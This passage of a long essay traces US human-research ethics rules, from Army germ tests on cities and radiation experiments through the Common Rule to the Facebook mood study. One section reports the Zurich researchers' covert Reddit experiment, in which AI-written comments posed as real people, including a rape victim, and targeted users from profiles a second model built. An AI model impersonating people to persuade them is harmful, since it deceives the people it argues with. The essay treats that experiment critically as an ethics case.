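A few outsiders heard rumours of the tests. A colleague told Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, about the San Francisco test, and Meselson found the Stanford doctors' article in a medical journal. In September 1975 he passed both on to a Senate staff member. According to Douglas, the public heard of the tests in December 1976, when the newspaper *Newsday* reported them. Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee held hearings on March 8 and May 23, 1977.

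The National Research Act was by then more than two years old, and its commission had already met to discuss the principles of the Belmont Report. The germ tests therefore cannot have helped bring about the Act or the commission, though they could in theory have influenced the commission's last year and a half of work. The U.S. Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977) records that Senator Richard Schweiker asked in the May session whether the commission was the right body to write safeguards for people exposed to military tests. Meselson did not take up the idea. He replied that requiring informed consent would rule out any large test. The Belmont Report mentions Tuskegee but not the germ tests, and the regulations that followed it in 1981 did not bind the Army. Any influence the tests had on the report or the regulations was probably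 slight.

The four scientists who testified in May agreed that no living simulant is completely safe. A large city has old people, sick people and patients whose drugs have weakened their defences, and fine droplets carry bacteria deeper into the lungs than ordinary contact does. Meselson also thought the tests had been useless, and called them "idle exercises". He knew of no protective measure that had resulted from them, and gas masks could be tested in sealed chambers.

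The Army's history warns against judging the tests with hindsight, because experts in 1950 considered the organisms harmless and the country feared a Soviet attack. This is a fair defence of the first test, but a weaker one for any use of *Serratia* after 1951, when the Stanford doctors reported a fatal infection in a journal that the Army's medical officers could read.

### The law of 1977 and its replacement

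Congress legislated within five months of the first hearing. A defence act of July 30, 1977 included a provision on the Defense Department's use of human subjects to test chemical and biological agents. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* summarises the provision as covering reports to congressional committees and notice to local civilian officials.

This law follows the facts of the scandal much more closely than the National Research Act followed those of Tuskegee. The Army had told neither Congress nor city governments about the tests, and the law required it to inform both. But it did not require the consent of the people in the test area. In May, when the House was considering a similar proposal, Meselson feared that a law requiring only health officials' approval would seem to permit tests on unsuspecting people and would weaken the treaty against biological weapons. He understood that the government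 had given up such tests.

The law also rested on an incomplete account, because details of the tests kept emerging for decades:

- In 1980 papers released under the Freedom of Information Act described a 1951 test at a naval supply centre in Norfolk, Virginia. The researchers had contaminated crates with a fungus there because many of the workers were Black and, they believed, more susceptible to a related disease.
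- In December 1984 the Chicago Tribune's *Army Tested Germs on Public in '64* (1984) reported the spraying at National Airport.
- In 2002 the Pentagon released papers on open-air tests of the 1960s in Alaska, Hawaii and Utah, some of them with nerve agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Open-Air Bioweapon Tests Reported* (2002). An official conceded that thousands of civilians in Hawaii and Alaska had probably not known that the military was spraying them with bacteria, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pentagon* reports.

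Like Tuskegee, the Norfolk test raises the question of why researchers chose those particular people. Congress had little chance to address that question in 1977 because the Norfolk papers did not come out until 1980.

In 1985 the political scientist Leonard Cole reported in *Operation Bacterium* that congressional staff who worked on foreign policy barely remembered the hearings. A Pentagon official told him that the research rules did not apply to open-air tests, because a vulnerability test was a weapons exercise and the people it exposed "would not, in fact, be experimental subjects". Alexander Capron, the lawyer who had directed the presidential commission on medical ethics, thought they were obviously subjects. Cole assumed that the 1974 Act bound every federal agency. It did not, so the Pentagon hardly needed this argument to escape the Act. The argument still matters because any rule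 that protects "subjects" depends on who counts as one.

In 1997, Congress replaced the 1977 provision with 50 U.S.C. 1520a, which forbids the Secretary of Defense to test chemical or biological agents on a civilian population or any other human subjects. The law allows exceptions for peaceful research, protection against such weapons, and law enforcement (FindLaw, 2024). Even then, every human subject must consent in advance, and the department must send Congress its plans and wait 30 days before testing.

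This is a much stronger rule, since nobody can obtain the consent of 800,000 people, but it still has two weak points. First, a test like the one in San Francisco could qualify for an exception as protection against biological weapons. The residents' safety would then depend on the consent clause, which would not cover them on the Pentagon official's reading because they would not be subjects. Capron's reading seems more natural, because the section itself refers to tests on a civilian population. Second, the section defines a biological agent as something that can cause disease or damage, and the department is the first to judge whether a new organism qualifies. *Serratia* would count today, but in 1950 the department judged it harmless.

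The section covers only the Defense Department, although the CIA had also tested drugs on unwitting people. In 1998 Congress extended a similar ban to every officer and employee of the United States, according to *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. Neither provision mentions radiation.

### *Nevin v. United States*

Nevin's family sued the government for wrongful death. According to Balcom, 67 descendants asked for $11 million, though a relative who was a lawyer said the family mainly wanted to find out what had happened. They partly succeeded, because the trial brought classified documents into the open.

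The family lost the case. The government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits but exempts decisions that involve an official's discretion, even if the official abused it. The trial court ruled for the government partly on this ground. On appeal, the family accepted that the choice of San Francisco was exempt but argued that the choice of bacterium was not.

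In *Mabel Nevin v. United States* (Choy, 1983), the appeal court asked whether the decision was part of planning policy or carrying it out, whether judges could assess it, and whether their doing so would hamper the government. General Anthony McAuliffe, the Army's chief chemical officer, had personally approved the bacterium after looking into its safety himself. He could have refused, and he did refuse a plan to use the same strain in the New York subway. The court concluded that he had weighed national security, secrecy and medical risk, and that judges were not equipped to reconsider such a choice. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the bacteria had killed Nevin.

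The exemption exists so that officials can make policy without fear of lawsuits. People harmed by a policy are usually told they can complain to their elected representatives, but this works only if voters know about the policy, and in 1950 they did not. The court's reasoning also gives the government more protection when a senior official approves a risky test than when a junior one makes a mistake in carrying it out.

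### The sheep at Dugway

An accident in Utah had much faster results. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, shortly after an aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX at the proving ground. The Army could not hide the dead animals, and the news was out within days. The Army paid the owner compensation without accepting blame.

In November 1969, twenty months later, Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical agents and of all biological warfare agents. Before such a test, the Secretary of Defense had to determine that national security required it, let federal health officials review its dangers, and inform Congress. Dugway closely fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, since ranchers, reporters and legislators all learned of the deaths at nearly the same time. The San Francisco test may have killed a person,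 but its possible victims were scattered among ordinary hospital patients, and nobody outside the Army knew about a test that could connect their cases.

The law of 1969 had other causes besides the sheep. Protesters were already attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and the Army's plans to move old chemical weapons across the country by rail had alarmed the public. The law did not cover simulants, which the Army did not regard as weapons. Legislators had little reason to include them, since they did not know that the Army was spraying them on cities.

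Six days after the law took effect, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the open-air tests on the public ended. The U.S. Army attributes his policy partly to criticism over Vietnam and partly to disarmament talks at the United Nations. The city tests stopped seven years before the public learned of them, for reasons that had little to do with the people exposed.

### The radiation experiments

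During the Cold War, government agencies also funded experiments that exposed people to radiation, often without their knowledge. *Military Medical Ethics* describes one in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave more than 70 boys at a state school cereal containing radioactive iron and calcium. The Atomic Energy Commission and Quaker Oats sponsored the work. In other experiments, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium.

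In 1986 a House subcommittee described 31 radiation experiments on about 695 people, most of whom had gained little or no medical benefit. According to the U.S. Congress briefing on its report, the subcommittee urged the Department of Energy to find the subjects and compensate them, but little happened. Then in November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published the names and life stories of several people who had received plutonium. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to open the department's records, and in January 1994 President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

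Some of the facts had been in print for years. The newspaper added names and faces, and it was lucky to publish after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the Secretary wanted disclosure. A scandal seems to need a receptive government as well as a good story.

*Human Experimentation*, a September 1994 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, identified hundreds of radiological, chemical and biological experiments that national security agencies had conducted on hundreds of thousands of subjects. It warned that the exact numbers might never be known.

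In October 1995, the advisory committee reported that it had found records of nearly 4,000 radiation experiments. It showed that officials had sometimes kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In 1947, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might turn public opinion against it or lead people to sue.

The committee also drew attention to an order from February 1953, nine months before the NIH Clinical Center adopted its policy. In it, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson told the armed services to follow the Nuremberg Code, including written consent, in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The order was top secret, and many of the researchers it applied to seem never to have seen it. The Army continued its tests on cities, maintaining that they had no subjects to ask for consent. A good rule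 was in place for most of the programme, but outsiders could not check whether anyone obeyed it.

Meselson told the Senate in 1977 that openness was the best protection against such abuses. Some findings are dangerous to publish, however. A report on how well germs spread through the New York subway, for instance, could help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold results from the public, but independent reviewers with security clearances could still have examined the plans. Openness is also not enough by itself, since the Tuskegee doctors published their work for decades. In these cases, secrecy delayed exposure until the experiments had ended, many subjects had died and, as the Army admits of its own programme, officials had destroyed some of the working papers.

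### Classified research after 1995

The advisory committee wanted stricter rules for classified research than for ordinary studies, because secrecy removes the usual checks. President Clinton accepted much of this in a memorandum of March 1997. It directed federal agencies to amend the Common Rule so that, in classified research:

- nobody could waive informed consent;
- subjects would learn that the project was classified and, in most cases, which agency was sponsoring it;
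- each review board would include a member from outside the government, and members could appeal against an approval;
- agencies would publish the number of their classified projects every year.

These measures would have given outsiders a role in secret research for the first time, but the agencies never wrote them into the Common Rule. The Defense Department adopted some of them in its own instructions, including the ban on waiving consent, but it can change those instructions without asking Congress or the public.

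The 2017 revision of the Common Rule added a list of activities that do not count as research. The list includes authorised operational activities in support of defence, intelligence and other national security missions, and each agency decides for itself which activities qualify. The Pentagon official whom Cole interviewed in 1985 had used much the same distinction to argue that the Army could spray a city without asking anyone.

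## What the Common Rule left out and what it fixed in place

The Common Rule is the closest the United States has come to a general law on research with human beings, but it mainly covers research that federal departments and agencies conduct or pay for. Much of its design comes from regulations that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare rushed out in 1974.

### From one department's regulations to fifteen

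The department, by then called HHS, rewrote those regulations in January 1981. The National Commission had wanted review boards to approve all research on people at any institution that received federal money for health research, whoever paid for the study. In 1979 the department proposed something close to this. Of the more than 500 people and organisations who commented, fewer than 100 addressed the point, and most of those objected. Some thought that compulsory review of privately funded work would violate academic freedom or even the First Amendment. The department's lawyers found no clear authority for such a requirement in the 1974 Act. HHS (1981) therefore limited the regulations to research that it conducted or funded, and asked institutions only for a statement of the principles they would follow in their other research.

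A few commentators wanted to confine the regulations to areas with documented abuses, which would have made them purely reactive. HHS refused because such a limit "could not assure reasonable protections against other foreseeable harms". But it exempted most surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour because it had found no evidence that this kind of research had hurt anyone.

Later in 1981 a presidential commission called on all federal agencies to adopt the HHS regulations. The White House science office appointed a committee in 1982, according to *Modernizing the Human Subjects Regulations*, an essay by the scientist Philip Rubin in The Regulatory Review. Fifteen departments and agencies took nine more years to agree on one text. They finished two years before the plutonium story of 1993, so that scandal did not influence the rule.

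### Why the revision took from 2011 to 2017

In July 2011 HHS and the White House science office asked for ideas on modernising the Common Rule, which had hardly changed in twenty years. Researchers now worked with genomes, stored tissue and databases of health records in ways few people had foreseen in 1991. The officials wanted to protect subjects better and reduce delays for researchers, but these aims often conflicted.

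By 2014 people involved feared that the government would abandon the project. President Obama told the science office to speed it up. A working group set up that February gave agencies outside HHS their first chance to discuss the changes together, more than two years after the process began. The agencies published a full proposal in September 2015 and received over 2,100 comments. Many complained that they could not judge the proposal because it relied on privacy standards and model consent forms that did not yet exist.

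The proposal's provisions on biospecimens, such as blood and tissue left over from medical care, drew the most comment. Rebecca Skloot's book *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* had recently told a wide public how scientists built an industry on cells taken from a Black cancer patient without her knowledge. The proposal would have required consent for research even on samples with no name attached. State health departments replied that the new requirements could cost newborn screening programmes millions of dollars a year. The preamble to the final rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), records that the federal departments dropped the consent requirement, along with a plan to extend the rule to some clinical trials that had no federal funding. They published the rule on January 19, 2017, the day before Obama left office, and it took effect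 in January 2019 after two postponements.

In 1973 and 1974, the department went from a proposal to a final regulation in less than eight months because it feared what Congress would do. That fear was absent in 2011, when the only real deadline was the end of a presidency. The slower process let officials discard ideas they had not thought through, unfortunately including two that would have narrowed large gaps in the rule.

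### Research with no federal money behind it

A company that pays for its own experiment on people does not need a review board under the Common Rule. Drug and device trials are the main exception, since the Food and Drug Administration has its own regulations for them. Universities can voluntarily promise the government to apply the rule to all their research, whoever pays for it. A few states go further, such as Maryland, which in 2002 extended the federal requirements to all research on people within the state.

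The need for review therefore depends on who pays for an experiment rather than how dangerous it is. One argument for this arrangement is that a government can set conditions on research it pays for without deciding what private citizens may investigate. The National Commission recommended wider coverage, but the department gave way to objections and legal doubts, so the gap was not an oversight caused by Tuskegee having been a government study. Even the commission's version would have covered only institutions that took federal money for health research, and most technology companies don't take any.

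### People known only through their data

The Common Rule covers only research that involves contact with people or information that identifies them. A scientist who receives hospital records or blood samples without names usually has no human subjects under the rule, and so needs neither consent nor review.

Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe who live in a side canyon of the Grand Canyon. The tribe had high rates of diabetes and hoped to learn why, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples to America. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe who had studied at the university, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation.

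The tribe and some of its members sued in 2004. A trial court dismissed the suits, but an appeals court revived them. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form had permitted the later studies.

The case became a standard example in research ethics, but it changed the federal rule only slightly. The 2017 revision recognises tribal laws that give subjects extra protection. It also requires consent forms to mention whether researchers may later strip the identifiers from a person's data or samples and use them without asking again. This warns future volunteers but doesn't help people whose samples are already stored. The revision also removed a protection. A 2014 law had treated federally funded research on newborns' dried blood spots as human subjects research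 and had barred review boards from waiving consent. According to the Federal Register, Congress had written that law to last only until the new Common Rule replaced it, and the new rule contained no equivalent.

### Harm to people outside the study

The Havasupai also had a grievance as a people. The migration research contradicted their belief that they originated in the canyon, and findings about inbreeding could stigmatise members who had never given blood. The Common Rule, which protects individual subjects, gives groups almost no protection.

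In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, noted that the regulations protect fetuses and newborns and require researchers to report unexpected problems that endanger "subjects or others", but do not otherwise address harm to outsiders. Many boards consider such harm anyway, and the committee recommended that they do so when the risk is more than minimal. It conceded that findings from anonymous data can also harm a community, and that no board has to review such work.

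This omission is surprising in a system that the public associates with Tuskegee, where some of the men's wives caught syphilis from them and some of their children were born with it. The government later compensated the infected partners and children. The drafters of 1974 adopted committees that NIH had designed to protect the people in its own hospital, and that older design seems to have influenced the rule more than the facts of the scandal did.

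Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, defends the limit. He describes a University of Wisconsin board that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new infectious disease to humans. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only after it was assured that others knew about the wider danger. Hausman thinks that was right. He argues that outsiders need stricter protection than subjects because they have not consented to anything. Research on plants or nanotechnology can also endanger them just as much as research on people, and a university committee cannot set policy for all of it.

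The rule also gives injured subjects no right to compensation. In riskier studies, researchers must tell people beforehand whether any payment or treatment will be available if something goes wrong, but they don't have to offer either. The Tuskegee survivors and families sued the government, which settled in 1974 for about $10 million. A department task force recommended compensation for injured subjects in 1977. In 2011 a presidential commission asked the government to consider a national compensation system, after a historian found that American researchers had deliberately infected Guatemalans with syphilis in the 1940s. The 2017 revision of the rule did not add a right to compensation.

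### The clause on long-range effects

The regulations require a review board to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge expected from the research. But under section 46.111(a)(2), the board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

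The National Commission suggested the clause in 1978, and HHS adopted it in 1981 even though a few commentators found it unclear. Researchers would understandably want it, since without it a board could block a study of school discipline or welfare payments because its members disliked the policies that might follow.

The clause also has the drawback that a board may treat valuable knowledge as a reason to approve a study but may not treat dangerous knowledge as a reason to refuse it. A board reviewing an experiment on persuasive software, for instance, would consider the people the software tries to persuade but would have to ignore the chance that a propagandist might use the results on millions of others. Hausman doubts the drafters believed all knowledge to be beneficial, and gives nuclear weapons as a counterexample. He thinks they wanted to keep the boards' task manageable and leave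 science policy to representative institutions. That division of labour is sensible, but it requires those institutions to do their part, and Hausman admitted in 2007 that they were not.

Boards differ in how they read the clause. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells reviewers not to count long-range effects as benefits. That reading is more even-handed than the regulation, which mentions only risks.

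### Facebook and emotional contagion

In June 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published a paper on whether emotions spread through social networks. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two had worked on the study at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had posts left out at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

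People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The effect was tiny, about one fewer emotional word per thousand by Kramer's description. Even so, many readers were angry that a company had tried to change people's moods without telling them.

Facebook had reviewed the study internally. Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only results, not individual users' data. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal's editor published an expression of concern, but acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule.

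A board might not have stopped the study. The rule lets boards waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that a board could properly have approved the study. But a board might have required the researchers to tell users afterwards or to exclude teenagers. The two law professors who argued that Facebook had broken Maryland's statute did not persuade the state to act.

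In October 2014 Facebook announced more training and an internal panel for sensitive studies, but this was another voluntary promise rather than oversight. In 2019 two senators introduced the DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to obtain consent for behavioural experiments and set up independent review boards. It died in committee, as did a later version. By then the scandal had lost its force, and there was no public anger to help a ready proposal pass.

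### The AI accounts on Reddit

Ten years after the Facebook paper, researchers at the University of Zurich planned a more intrusive experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months from late 2024, AI models wrote 1,783 comments there, by The Decoder's count, under accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, although the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

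Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team began with 34 accounts, but that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. Some of the remaining 13 claimed identities relevant to the argument, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model searched the target's old posts for clues to age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers' instructions to that model, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

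In the team's draft, the personalised comments changed the original poster's stated view in about 18 percent of cases, several times the rate for human commenters. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears, because it relies on the marks forum members award to arguments that change their view, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project. It called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers ignored at least the last part of it. They nevertheless told forum members that the committee had approved their approach. According to Swissinfo, the university later said that the lead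 researcher had left in September and had begun the experiment only afterwards. Swiss law requires approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for an experiment on political argument.

The moderators learned of the study from the researchers and told their members in April 2025. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, describing the risks as minimal and declining to block publication. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish. The comments from their accounts remained available to others, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive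 tactics in them.

The researchers' best argument was that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, so studies with paid volunteers could not show what a hostile actor might achieve with unsuspecting people. Later work supports the premise but weakens the conclusion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Artificial settings can mislead, but the experimenters learned this from recruited participants and without inventing a rape victim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent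 and two bodies reviewed the work, yet the researchers still did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

A binding review might have stopped the Zurich team, which is an argument for boards like the American ones. But an American board would have judged the risk to each user separately. The moderators were most upset by the harm to the forum as a whole, where members could no longer assume they were talking to people. The Common Rule barely recognises that kind of harm. The board would also have had no authority over the experiment if a company had run it with its own money.

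The law changed very little. The Zurich committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and promised better detection. These are useful steps, but each organisation can abandon them at any time.

### How the first design persisted

Critics of the boards complain much more about what the rule covers than about what it omits. Committees at each institution, written consent forms, and procedures designed for medicine were early choices that have proved especially durable.

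Local committees made sense when most studies took place in one hospital. Trials later spread across dozens of sites, and each site's board reviewed the same plan. Lee Green and colleagues measured the effect in 2006 when they sought permission for a low-risk observational study at 43 veterans' clinics. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the applications over 19 months. All the boards applied the same federal regulation, so most of the variation must have come from the boards themselves.

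The government had plenty of warning. In 2002 Ezekiel Emanuel, who led the bioethics department at the NIH Clinical Center, testified that "everyone seems dissatisfied" and proposed regional boards instead of local ones. The 2017 revision required a single board for most multi-site studies within the United States starting in January 2020, 46 years after the federal health department made local review compulsory.

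Consent forms became longer as institutions added warnings to protect themselves. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that this can kill people. One of his examples is ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments that reported in 1988. British doctors could explain the trial briefly to patients in distress, while American hospitals required detailed forms and recruited far fewer people. Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider have estimated that the slower recruitment delayed the results by months and caused thousands of deaths. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how fast doctors would have adopted the treatment, but delaying an effective treatment clearly causes some deaths. Review boards are hardly ever blamed for such delays, although they are blamed when a subject dies.

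Schneider's *The Censor's Hand* (2015) adds that boards need not publish their reasons or follow their own earlier decisions, and that researchers have no right to appeal a refusal to a court or higher board. Federal regulators and boards can disagree even about simple matters. In the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University tested a catheter-insertion checklist in about a hundred Michigan intensive care units, and bloodstream infections fell by roughly two-thirds. The university's board had considered the project exempt. In 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the HHS regulations, decided it was not, and data collection stopped. OHRP allowed the work to resume a few months later, after a public outcry.

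Social scientists had a different complaint. Zachary Schrag, the historian who described how the 1974 regulations came to cover anthropologists' conversations, argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials applied medical rules to social research without first finding out what harm it did. HHS expected the exemptions of 1981 to settle most of this, but it later advised institutions not to let researchers decide for themselves whether they were exempt, so many still had to apply to a board to have their exemption confirmed. Robert Levine, an expert on research ethics, complained in 2002 that boards treated social research "as if it were very risky". The 2017 revision took oral history, journalism and biography out of the definition of research, which corrected part of a drafting mistake from 1974.

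Some of the strictness came from later scandals. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 2001. Federal officials responded to Roche's death by suspending nearly all federally funded research on people at the university. Whitney believes boards elsewhere learned from such shutdowns to put protecting their institution first. If so, scandals greatly changed how the rule worked without changing its text.

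### What the boards' defenders reply

Defenders can point out that the critics contradict each other, since some say the boards are too strict and others say they are too weak. Schatz (2003), in *Are the Rationale and Regulatory System for Protecting Human Subjects*, blames many of the faults on poor funding and patchy enforcement, which the government could fix without replacing the system. He describes the system as audited self-regulation, in which researchers take part but cannot fully control the outcome because boards must include outsiders and non-scientists. He also thinks inconvenience is a poor objection to the duty of review, because researchers use other people for their own purposes and those people are owed a serious review even if it takes time.

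This last point is strong for a trial of an untested drug but weaker for a study that uses a questionnaire or checklist. Reviewing such studies takes time away from those that need more attention, as HHS recognised in 1981.

Neither side can show how much harm the boards prevent. In 1981 HHS wrote that the method had "proven to be successful", but it gave no comparison with research that no board had reviewed. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of the boards in 2011 and found plenty about cost and inconsistency but no study that measured whether subjects were safer. In 2023, nearly half a century after Congress made the boards compulsory, the congressional auditors at GAO recommended that HHS work out how to assess their effectiveness. The government estimated that the 2017 revision would bring $1.9 billion in benefits over ten years and cost $528 million, but it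 listed better protection for subjects among the benefits it could not quantify.

This kind of ignorance helps keep a first design in place. A reformer cannot prove that fewer reviews would be safe, and an official who relaxed them would be blamed for the next death. The evidence on cost and inconsistency justifies lighter review of low-risk studies, which the 2017 revision partly introduced. That evidence does not show that experiments like Tuskegee would be as rare today without the boards.

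### Belmont principles for AI training data

In February 2024 researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, proposed applying the three Belmont principles to AI. Developers train models on text and images from millions of people, most of whom never agreed to it. The researchers argued that respect for persons would require informed consent to the use of such data, and that beneficence would require studies that minimise risk. Justice would apply differently, because the Belmont Report was mostly concerned with researchers who chose vulnerable people too readily, whereas AI systems often work badly for people whom developers left out of the data. Face recognition trained mainly on one group, for instance, makes more mistakes with others.

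Kristen Greene, a co-author, said that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel". But the existing rules fit AI research badly, for reasons raised at a federal workshop later that year. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) reports Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech as saying that many AI projects will not readily fit the definition of human subjects research, and that many of those that do will be exempt. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind said that boards review surprisingly few AI studies that involve participants.

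Benjamin Silverman, who chairs review boards for a Boston hospital group, thought that AI was also undermining the distinction between anonymous and identifiable data. A model can identify whose record it has by matching patterns across several datasets. If researchers can no longer make data truly anonymous, they have a stronger reason to ask for consent. But Silverman doubted that anyone could get consent for datasets as large as AI needs. The people who agreed would not be typical of the population, so a model trained only on their data might treat everyone else less fairly. Respect for persons would then conflict with justice, and the Belmont Report does not rank the two principles.

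The proposal had produced no binding federal rule by late 2026, and the researchers had not asked for one. NIST presented the paper as the researchers' own work, not official guidance, and Greene said, "We're not advocating more government regulation." A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information, but does not require them to get anyone's consent.

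Federal agencies could bring more research under the Common Rule without a new law. The 2017 revision requires them to reconsider at least every four years what counts as identifiable information. If they decided that AI had made most records without names identifiable, the rule would cover research on those records, though only research that the government conducts or funds.

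## Genetic engineering: rules written before any disaster

On July 26, 1974, two weeks after President Nixon signed the National Research Act, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining genes from different organisms. The experiments had not hurt anyone. Within two years NIH had issued detailed safety rules for this work.

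A typical experiment starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium. The researcher cuts the loop open with an enzyme, inserts a gene from another species, such as a frog, and puts the loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, both new cells receive a copy of the gene. The NIH official Bernard Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the result is still almost entirely a bacterium, because it has thousands of its own genes. But the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what an altered strain might do there.

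### How the scientists raised the alarm

The alarm began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the product into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed NIH when it issued the rules.

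Pollack's fear had some basis. In the early 1960s, researchers found SV40 in some lots of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells. Several million people had received the vaccine. By 1973 there was no sign of extra cancers among them, so the episode looked like a near miss.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a scientific meeting about joining two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and published their request. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee wrote the letter of July 1974.

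The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. It conceded that the concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

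As at Tuskegee, insiders knew of the problem first, but this time they held a press conference about it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, though this can only be known of research done openly. According to the historian of science Matthew Cobb in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation to the international meeting were involved in it.

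### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. About 150 people attended, most of them leading molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing about the meeting until it was over.

The scientists disagreed widely. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, a biologist at NIH and one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. The risks were also hard to assess, because the experiments that seemed most dangerous were often the ones that could show whether the danger was real.

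On the third evening several lawyers spoke. One described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might have the final say on laboratory rules. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) they had warned that if the scientists did not act, "there would be others who would step in", and that those others would know and care less about the research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish. They wanted to prevent accidents but also to keep control of their field, much as health officials had rushed out regulations in 1973 to forestall Congress.

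The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and Berg put it to a vote the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and the geneticist Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter that began the pause. The day after the vote, the new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

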